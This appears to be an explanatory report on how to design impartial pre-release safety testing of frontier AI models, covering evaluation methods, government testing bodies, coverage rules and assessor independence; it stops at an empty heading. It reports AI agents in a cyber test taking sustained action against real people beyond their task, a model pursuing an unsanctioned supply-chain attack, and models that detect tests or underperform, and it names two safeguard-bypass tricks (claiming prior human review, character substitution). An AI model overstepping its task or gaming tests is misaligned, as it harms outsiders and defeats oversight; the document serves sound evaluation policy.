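# Designing a standard method for impartial safety testing of advanced AI models before release

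## What pre-release testing is and who does it today

Pre-release assessment is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by someone other than its developer, the company that trained it, before the public can use it. Assessors test frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models can write software, answer questions about laboratory work and carry out long tasks on a computer, abilities that could also help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. Before release, the developer can still postpone the launch or add protections. Problems are harder to address after release, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

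The British and American governments both run pre-release tests under voluntary agreements with developers, but they have no common method. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

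### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has four parts: a model, a harness, a set of tasks and a scorer. The harness (also called a scaffold) is the software around the model. It gives the model the task and tools such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it until it finishes or reaches a set limit. The tasks usually form a test set, or benchmark, which is a fixed collection with rules for scoring. The scorer grades what the model did.

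The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, uses "capture the flag" exercises extensively, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). The assessor hides a string of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. Scoring is easy because the string is either right or wrong. Answers to open-ended questions are harder to mark, so the institute has a second language model grade them against a rubric that domain experts wrote, and it calibrates this grader against marks from human experts.

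Suppose an assessor gives a model 50 flag exercises. The model finds 15 flags with a harness that allows 30 commands per exercise, and 28 with one that allows 300 commands and feeds error messages back to the model. The score rises from 30% to 56%, although the model and the tasks are the same. These numbers are invented, but people who run such tests know the effect well. A score therefore depends on the harness and its settings as well as on the model and the tasks. Adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows what it can do is called elicitation. The institute said in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to eliciting the most a model can do.

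The flags are a proxy for a construct, meaning the ability or tendency the assessor wants to measure, which here might be skill at attacking real networks. Accurate scoring does not show that they are a good proxy. The institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area was no evidence of weakness in another.

### Capability, safeguards, propensity and uplift

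Most government testing so far has measured capability, meaning whether a model can do a given thing at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that such tests look for abilities that could raise risks to public safety, for instance by making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, by enabling advanced cyber threats, or through some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it knows, the UK institute asks developers for a helpful-only version, one without refusal training, alongside the version the public will get.

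Tests of safeguards run on the public version. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent harmful use, and the assessor tries to get past them. In earlier work with Anthropic, US government testers found that claiming a human had already reviewed a request, or substituting characters in it, could bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Capability results and safeguards results cannot replace each other. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be as useless to an attacker today as a weak model with none, but it becomes dangerous as soon as someone bypasses those safeguards.

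Propensity is how a model tends to behave when nothing forces it to behave that way. The UK AI Security Institute saw an example by accident in August 2026, during a cyber capability test. It had given AI agents (models that act on their own through tools) access to the internet because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. A score based only on completed tasks would not have captured this. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October it could resume most of its work, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of runs.

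Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. One group works on a task with the model, another uses existing tools such as internet search, and the assessor compares their results. These studies come closest to measuring what a government wants to know, because a model can recite a great deal of chemistry without making a novice any more dangerous than a search engine would. But they are slow, need careful design, and must use a harmless substitute for the real task. The institute uses them sparingly, mainly to learn what level of measured capability should cause concern, and then tracks models against that level with cheaper automated tests.

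In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model by hand to test its capabilities or its safeguards. Sometimes they work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, and sometimes they start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Red teaming finds things that a fixed test set would miss, but the institute usually tests each scenario only once, which makes the findings hard for others to check.

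### The British institute

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Within a year of being set up, it had tested several models before release.

Its 2024 lessons are still a useful account of what the work involves. Time was the main constraint, so the institute proposed three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If it finds something worrying, testers move to a standard tier, which involves one to two weeks of hand-tuned elicitation, new attack strategies and some red teaming. The heaviest tier takes several weeks, with full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The institute called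 this system an ideal to work towards and acknowledged that nobody knew how well a reassuring result in a light tier predicts the result of a heavier one. If the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, testers won't go on to run the slower tests that would have found it.

The institute also adopted a form of preregistration. Before it receives a model, staff write down the background, tasks, scoring rules, elicitation protocol and format of the results, and have a draft of the report reviewed. They leave the final prompts and settings open because these depend on the model. This procedure covers much of what a standard method would need, but the institute wrote it for its own use. The institute judged the science "too nascent" for an independent test to certify a model as safe.

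The institute relies on companies to share models voluntarily because it has no legal power to make them do so (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). This became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies review new models before the British testers saw them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the institute, according to Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The institute regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the reversal allows American developers to share models with Britain but does not require them to. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence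 of any outcome".

### The American centre

The US counterpart has had three names. According to NIST, the government set it up within that agency as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which he announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Its official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name probably changed again because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. By 12 October the UK institute was using the new name. Most of the centre's published work still carries the name CAISI, which remains more convenient to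 use.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release and, as CIO Dive noted, afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld, and developers had sometimes supplied versions with reduced safeguards. That total includes both released and unreleased models, so it does not show how many assessments came early enough to affect a launch. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would apply and that NIST had since removed its press release about the agreements.

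CAISI's mandate covers unclassified tests, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An executive order of 2 June 2026 assigned classified testing of cyber capability to the Treasury and two security agencies, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

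The centre is small and unsettled. It has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The same story reports that the centre no longer publishes its research, which looks too strong, because NIST's list of notices includes one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* had passed on a Wall Street Journal report in June that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. Outsiders mostly lack the results for unreleased American models, which are the ones that pre-release assessment is for.

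### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move from institutional safety frameworks towards comparable, scientific measurement. The Network is a forum for agreeing on methods and has no power over developers, though the EU has its own enforcement powers under the AI Act.

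The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they build the test. They should report their methods and choices fully enough for others to replicate the results, describe each evaluation and its elicitation separately, and put the headline findings in language a policymaker can follow. They should decide whether they want to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, and design the test accordingly. They should check quality even when resources are short, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did. They should also estimate the uncertainty in their results, test under realistic conditions, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

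These points are sensible, but following them would not make two countries' results agree. Two assessors could follow all eight and still publish very different scores for the same model if one aimed for the best possible performance and the other for ordinary use. The agreement also covers only automated evaluations, as the American announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), specifies in the rest of its title. This leaves out red teaming by hand and uplift studies.

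The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm
- what to put first when money, people and time are short
- how much to disclose about methods, when disclosure could help others reproduce a dangerous capability
- how flexible a report template should be
- how to test whole AI systems, with their tools and surroundings, as well as the models inside them

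Anyone designing a shared method has to answer all of these questions, at least provisionally. The UK has committed to expanding the agreed points into more detailed best-practice documentation later in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations. Sharing software makes it easier to repeat a test, but the institutes still have to agree on which tests to run.

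### What "standard", "impartial" and "reproducible" mean

A method is standard if assessors write it down before they see the model, follow the same steps for every model it covers, and record each departure. This is a weaker requirement than a formal technical standard backed by a standards body. The UK's AI Security Institute hopes its current work on best practice could later inform formal standards, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

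Testing is impartial if nobody with a stake in the result can change it and every developer gets the same treatment, including comparable access, comparable time, and equal effort at elicitation. Government ownership does not guarantee this. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. CAISI's mandate also includes work to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which is in tension with testing American and Chinese models on equal terms.

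A result is reproducible if a different assessor, testing the same model for the same construct, gets a result that agrees within the stated uncertainty. Repeatability is a lower bar, requiring only that one assessor get consistent results from repeated runs of one setup. In the flag example, the assessor with the generous harness might find 27 to 29 flags every time, while a colleague abroad with the less generous one keeps finding 15. Each assessor's results are repeatable, but they are not reproducible because the two assessors disagree. The Network's members use "repeatable" more loosely, to include replication by others, so a written method should define both words.

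### What a written method has to fix

1. Which models the assessor tests, how long before release, and for which risks.
2. Who the assessor is, who pays for it and appoints its head, and who can overrule it.
3. Which versions of the model the developer hands over, with what information, and how many weeks the assessor gets.
4. Which test sets to use, what evidence links each one to a real harm, and who keeps the tasks secret.
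5. How hard to work at elicitation, with which harness, and how to check the scorer.
6. What to do when a model recognises that it is being tested, cheats or deliberately underperforms.
7. How many runs to make, how to state the uncertainty, and where to set each threshold, the result that calls for a stated action.
8. How closely a second country's result must match the first, and who investigates when it does not.
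9. On what terms anyone may compare models from different developers.
10. Who sees the results, what the public learns and when, and what follows if a model crosses a threshold.

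## Deciding which models to test, when, and for what

A test is worth running if somebody would act differently depending on the result. A written method therefore starts from a decision, such as whether a developer should release a model on the planned date, give it to a limited group first, or add safeguards. The assessor works back from that decision to a threat model, which describes who could do what harm with the model, or how the model itself could cause harm. From the threat model, the assessor derives a question that a test can answer. The International Network left open whether every evaluation needs a threat model, but a pre-release assessment almost certainly does, because the assessor has a few weeks and far more possible tests than it could run.

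### A cyber example

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to the public in six weeks. The government must decide whether to ask the developer to delay that release and first give the model only to hospitals, banks and software companies, so that they can find and fix their weaknesses before attackers get the model.

The assessor then describes an attacker, such as a gang that extorts money from hospitals. The gang can get onto one office computer by buying stolen passwords, but none of its members can get from there to the server that holds the patient records, and people with that skill are scarce and expensive. A model that can cross the network would therefore help the gang much more than one that writes better phishing emails, which would add little to the access it can already buy.

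So the question becomes: starting from an ordinary employee's login on a simulated hospital network, with no expert help and $1,000 of computing, how often does the model reach the records server? Each condition comes from the threat model. The gang can buy the login, the budget is what it could afford, and expert help is what it lacks. The assessor should also put the best model already on sale through the same network, because a delay achieves little if the gang can rent the ability today. If the old model reaches the server in 1 of 20 attempts and the new one in 12, there is a case for the delay. If the old model already manages 11, the case is weak, although the government then has a more urgent problem. (The numbers are invented, and how many attempts are enough is a statistical question.)

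A different threat model leads to a different test. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks to manage, and loss of control needs no attacker. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation of its own incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. A test for loss of control needs to measure how often a model acts against systems outside its task when doing so would help it finish. The hospital test cannot measure this, because there the model attacks only what the assessor has told it to attack.

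Before testing, the assessor can write down what it would recommend after a high, a middling and a low score. If the recommendation is the same each time, the assessor should drop the test. Threat models can also be wrong, and the sign of this is a run of real incidents that follow none of the routes they list. People who respond to real attacks should therefore review the list regularly.

### Choosing which models to cover

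The simplest coverage rule uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model, which the developer can estimate before training starts. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's line. The developer could make such a model considerably more capable by letting it work longer on each task, without adding to the training total. The rule also misses small, efficient models and foreign developers that don't disclose their figures, and it catches large models that can do nothing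 dangerous. It is therefore better for deciding when to notify the assessor than for judging whether a model is dangerous.

A quick capability screen, like the one in AISI's lightest tier, measures something closer to the danger. But the assessor needs the model before it can tell whether the rule covers it, so a developer can avoid the rule by not sharing its model. The screen can also miss a model if the harness is poor or the model deliberately underperforms. The threshold for further testing should be low, since a false alarm adds only a week or two of work. Assessors can usually screen openly released and foreign models only after release, but this is still worth doing.

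In its first year, AISI chose systems that it thought likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general ability. This suits an institute that wants to learn where the frontier is, but it is a flawed safety rule because a model can fall behind the state of the art and still be dangerous. If last year's best model could cross the hospital network, a cheaper model that matches it this year can too, but it would not count as state of the art. Whether a model is tested should therefore depend on a fixed level of ability, which the assessor revises when defences change.

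A third possibility is to rely on developers to declare which of their models are dangerous enough to test. Many have already written down what they would look for. Twenty companies had committed to writing safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had published them, none of them Chinese. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had found in 2024 that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as those for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The developer knows its model best and can warn others early. But it also has the most to lose from a delay, and two developers may set different thresholds.

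Finally, a government can set and apply its own threshold. All developers then face the same threshold, which they cannot change, and the government can draw on intelligence about real attackers. If the threshold is secret, developers cannot train a model to stay just under it, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly. Which developers escape testing depends on how the government defines the scope. The United States is a current example.

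### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of the order concerns defence. Agencies must harden their own networks, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 3 covers testing and gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce two things, in consultation with White House and Commerce officials.

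One was a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same agency both sets and applies the standard. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

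The other was a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access in order to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

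The period is at most thirty days, counted back from the release to partners, which may come some time before the public release. Under the closing provision of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

The order's coverage depends on both a government threshold and a developer's declaration, because the government cannot test a model before release if its developer never comes forward. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking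 would not qualify, and would have to come to the government's attention through CAISI's separate agreements.

It is less clear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that sued to obtain the framework, recounts this in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). After seeing this happen to a competitor, a developer may well volunteer for the review. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives told the Wall Street Journal it would be risky to bypass the review.

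### The August 2026 framework

The White House completed the framework by the August deadline, according to an official cited in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It had still not published the text by early November. The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit first produced 132 pages, which were almost entirely redacted, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found in response to a narrowed request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the records from the government's index, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

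The grounds for withholding it include national security. This is hard to reconcile with what an official told Axios in August, that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Trump's order classified only the benchmarking process.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended briefings. Ramkumar's sources said that it covers closed, proprietary American models with state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking. They said it exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same. The sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not Meta and SpaceX. They also thought that developers and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

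Reviews have gone ahead nonetheless. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department manages them and that the government had reviewed top models from all three of those companies. The withheld records also include 28 communications to AI companies, dated June to September, that name trusted partners cleared for early access.

The exemption for open models is the weakest part of the reported design, because testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards later, but anyone who downloads an open model can try to train its safeguards away. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models worked, but that the effect would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.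 The arguments for the exemption are that the White House wants to avoid slowing American developers down, and that an open model less capable than closed ones already on sale may add little to what attackers can do.

A shared method could apply the coverage rules in sequence. Developers would notify the assessor of any model that exceeds a compute threshold or approaches a threshold in their own policies, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. The assessor would screen all of these models and fully test those above a fixed capability level. It would also screen foreign and undeclared models on the day they appear. If a foreign developer released a dangerous open model without warning, the assessor still could not test it before release, and no coverage rule can change that without the cooperation of the developer's government.

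### Testing before internal use

The hospital gang cannot use a model until the developer releases it, so testing shortly before release is early enough for that threat. Other threats start earlier. A developer's staff may use a new model for months before the public does, to write software or to help build the next model. During that time the model may work as an agent with access to the company's code and passwords, and a thief who copies the weights gets a model without any of the safeguards the developer planned to add for the public. AISI's incident happened inside a testing organisation and involved no malicious user.

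Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that AISI's October 2026 post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* addresses gaps that appear while companies are still training and evaluating their models. A test tied to the release date leaves such a gap. Suppose staff start using a model on 10 March, the government receives it on 1 June, and trusted partners get it on 1 July. The government would have used its full 30 days, but staff would have been using the model for almost twelve weeks before anyone outside the company tested it.

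American officials seem to have seen part of the problem. According to reporting summarised by the Protect Democracy Project, the framework restricts employees' access to a covered model during the review, keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. But these controls start only when the review does, so in the example they would interrupt internal use that had already begun.

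During an earlier test, the developer is still changing the model, so the result may not hold for the version it releases, and the assessor has to repeat some of the work. A sensible compromise is to split the tests by threat model. Before staff can run the model as an agent on the company's own systems, the assessor tests whether it oversteps its instructions and checks how well the developer protects the weights. Tests of misuse and of public safeguards can wait until the release version exists. The method has to define when the first tests are due by what the model can access, such as live code or credentials, because a developer could otherwise delay them by describing months of heavy use as an experiment.

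### When to test again

An assessment applies to one version of a model in one setup. Trump's order has no rule for later versions, and the Network's eight points of agreement don't cover retesting. CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to "major new models", according to the Congressional Research Service, which leaves open what counts as major. A written method could start from these triggers:

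| Change | Why it matters | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | The model may gain skills or lose its tendency to refuse | Quick screen, then the full capability tests if the score rises |
| The developer adds tools, more agents or longer time limits | The same weights can get further on the same task | Capability tests in the new setup |
| The developer weakens or removes a safeguard | Users can reach abilities that it had blocked | Safeguards tests |
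| Access widens from partners to the public, or customers can fine-tune the model | More people can attack the safeguards, with better means | Safeguards tests, including attempts to train refusals away |
| The developer decides to publish the weights | Nobody can recall them or patch the copies | Full assessment that assumes users will remove the safeguards |
| An incident or an outside finding contradicts the result | The first assessment missed something | Tests for that threat model, after correcting the method |

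Developers update their models often, and a full assessment each time would overwhelm any government body. A short screen on every update is feasible, but the assessor has to compare the score with that of the last fully tested version. If it compares each update only with the one before, small gains can add up unnoticed. With a trigger of five percentage points, four updates that each add three points would raise the score by twelve without causing a new full assessment. If the assessor compared them with the last fully tested version, the second update would trigger a full assessment because the score would have risen by six points.

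## Keeping the assessor independent

An assessor has to use judgement at almost every step, such as deciding whether an update is large enough to test, how long to work on elicitation, or how to word a worrying result. A developer or government that can influence those judgements can change the outcome of an assessment without changing any scores. To find out whether anyone has that influence, it helps to ask who pays, who chooses the assessor, who controls access, who picks the tests, who may edit or block the report, and where the assessor's staff come from and go next.

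An assessor may be independent in one of these respects but not in another. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its evaluations. But according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which developers sell the use of their models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

### Existing rules and proposals

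Laboratories that test brake pads or drinking water can already work to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Under the standard, a laboratory is responsible for its own impartiality and must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its work. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those that arise from its own relationships or those of its staff. A note to the impartiality clauses gives possible sources of risk, such as ownership, management, shared resources, finances and contracts. When the laboratory finds a risk, it must be able to show how it removes or reduces that risk.

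"Other pressures" covers pressure from a minister as well as from a client, so the clauses suit a government assessor. But they set no limits, so a laboratory that earns half its income from one client can still comply if it can show how it manages the risk. That may be enough for brake pads, because another laboratory can buy the same pads and repeat the test. A method for AI needs firmer rules, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and nobody can get a model before release without its developer's consent.

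In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). If enough evaluators refuse work below a shared minimum, a developer cannot get worse terms accepted by choosing the evaluator keenest for the job. But the members have set conditions that they would have to meet themselves, so a government that adopts AEF-1 should have someone outside the Forum check compliance. The EU had not finished its own rules by June 2026, when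 the AI Office was still asking experts what independence requirements external evaluators should meet, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of private auditors, some for profit and some not, who would verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to confidential information. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell the reader how much the auditor had to take on trust:

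- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At AAL-2 the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

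Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels matter for independence because an assessor with no financial conflicts of interest still depends on the developer if it cannot check what the developer tells it. An assessor that takes the developer's word that the model it tested is the one the public will get is probably working at AAL-1, and should say so in its report.

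### Money and the choice of assessor

If a developer pays its assessor directly, the assessor knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Britain and the United States avoid this by funding their testing bodies with public money, but a method that also uses private assessors needs another way to pay them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to make the first payment. Pooling the money weakens the tie between each developer and its assessor, but developers could stop paying into a voluntary fund after a run of bad results.

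*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting assessors' funding and distributing it as separate problems. A government could collect a compulsory levy from developers, at a rate it fixes for several years, and let a board with no developer members distribute the money. A cut in an assessor's budget soon after an unwelcome report would be the warning sign.

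*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend critically on any single funder and that companies hold no board seats. A method can apply the funding rule by capping each developer's share of an assessor's income, but the cap has to count gifts in kind. For example, an assessor might receive $8 million in cash, including $1 million from one developer, plus free use of that developer's models worth another $2 million. The developer's share would be an eighth if only cash counted, but 30% ($3 million of $10 million) with the free use included.

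Donations from individuals are harder to classify. AVERI, which Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage told the outlet that these donors "would like to see more accountability". That is plausible, and their donations are not company money, but employees often hold shares in their employer. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, which should cover these donations.

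A developer that chooses its own assessor can look for a lenient one even if someone else pays. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that no auditor can compete by offering gentler ones. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees auditors of listed companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Under a government-run method, it would be simpler for a public body to assign assessors from an accredited list. The developer could object only on stated grounds, such as an assessor's work for a competitor. The public body would record each objection, because a developer that keeps objecting to assessors who have found problems is probably looking for a lenient one.

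Assigning the same team every time risks familiarity bias and capture. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with evaluators who work inside a developer, recommends rotation to reduce both. A completely new team would spend part of its few weeks learning how the developer's systems work, so it makes more sense to change the lead assessor every second or third assessment and keep some of the others.

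### Control of access and tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews literature reporting that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. METR's list of evaluations, for example, marks those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with the company, while METR examined models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement. An evaluator can do useful work on models that are already public, but it needs the developer's permission to test each new model before release.

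The agreement should therefore fix the terms of access before anyone sees a result, apply the same terms to every developer, and protect good-faith testing from legal action. If a developer narrows or withdraws access, the assessor should say so publicly. Governments need to accept this rule too, since the White House caused the interruption in British access to Mythos. Access that shrinks after a bad result is one sign of trouble. It is harder to spot an assessor that has stopped asking for things it expects the developer to refuse, and only a record of its requests over several assessments would show this.

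Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that create and sell AI also play a large part in designing and promoting the evaluations that governments use to govern it. They argue that people describe these evaluations in the language of standards, which suggests agreement that experts have not reached. An assessor that borrows a developer's test set may therefore adopt the developer's view of which harms matter, even if it runs the tests scrupulously.

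A workable rule is that the assessor chooses the tests and registers them before it receives the model. The assessor may also run tests the developer proposes, but it labels them as such in the report and counts them towards a threshold only if it runs them on every developer's models. Somebody should ask why if an assessor's list closely matches the one in the developer's own safety report, or if the assessor removes a test after meeting with the developer.

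### Control of the report

Developers have good reasons to see a draft, since they can spot factual mistakes and may need to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting the companies influence the conclusions.

In the hospital example, the assessor might report in its draft that the new model reached the records server in 12 of 20 attempts. The developer then shows that two of the successful attempts ran on the wrong version of the model. This is a factual correction, so the assessor should change the result to 10 of 18 or repeat the two attempts. The developer also asks the assessor to replace "reached the server" with "showed some ability under artificial conditions". This would change the conclusion without new evidence, so the assessor should refuse and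 print the developer's view beside its own.

The method could give developers five working days to comment in writing and require the assessor to log every change with the reason for it. If the two still disagree, ISO/IEC 17025 offers a useful model, because it requires somebody who took no part in the original work to decide or approve the laboratory's answer to a complaint. Comparing the first draft with the final version is the best check, and a report whose conclusions have become milder without new data has probably come under pressure. Delay has a similar effect. If reports with bad results regularly take longer to appear than those with good ones, someone may be holding them back. (How much of a report the public should see is a separate matter.)

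Assessors also need control of their own notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the independence of the work, or at least its credibility. Assessors may have to use the developer's computers for security reasons, and the developer could then read their notes before they reach a conclusion. They could instead keep their notes on their own machine inside the developer's building, or deposit a sealed copy with a third party.

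### Where staff come from and go next

Few people know how to test frontier models, and they move between developers, governments and evaluation groups. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI, now works at Transluce, whose *AI Evaluator Forum* launch announcement lists him as a speaker. Such moves are not improper, and barring everyone with industry experience would leave an assessor short of qualified people. But a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

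Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. A small public body may struggle to recruit if these cover the whole industry, so it looks better to start with limits tied to the company being assessed. Nobody would assess a company that had employed them in the past two years, or join a developer within a year of working on its assessment. Staff would declare shares and any job discussions in a register, and anyone with a conflict would work on other models. Because the field is so small, a register with no declarations would be suspicious.

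### The OpenAI dismissals

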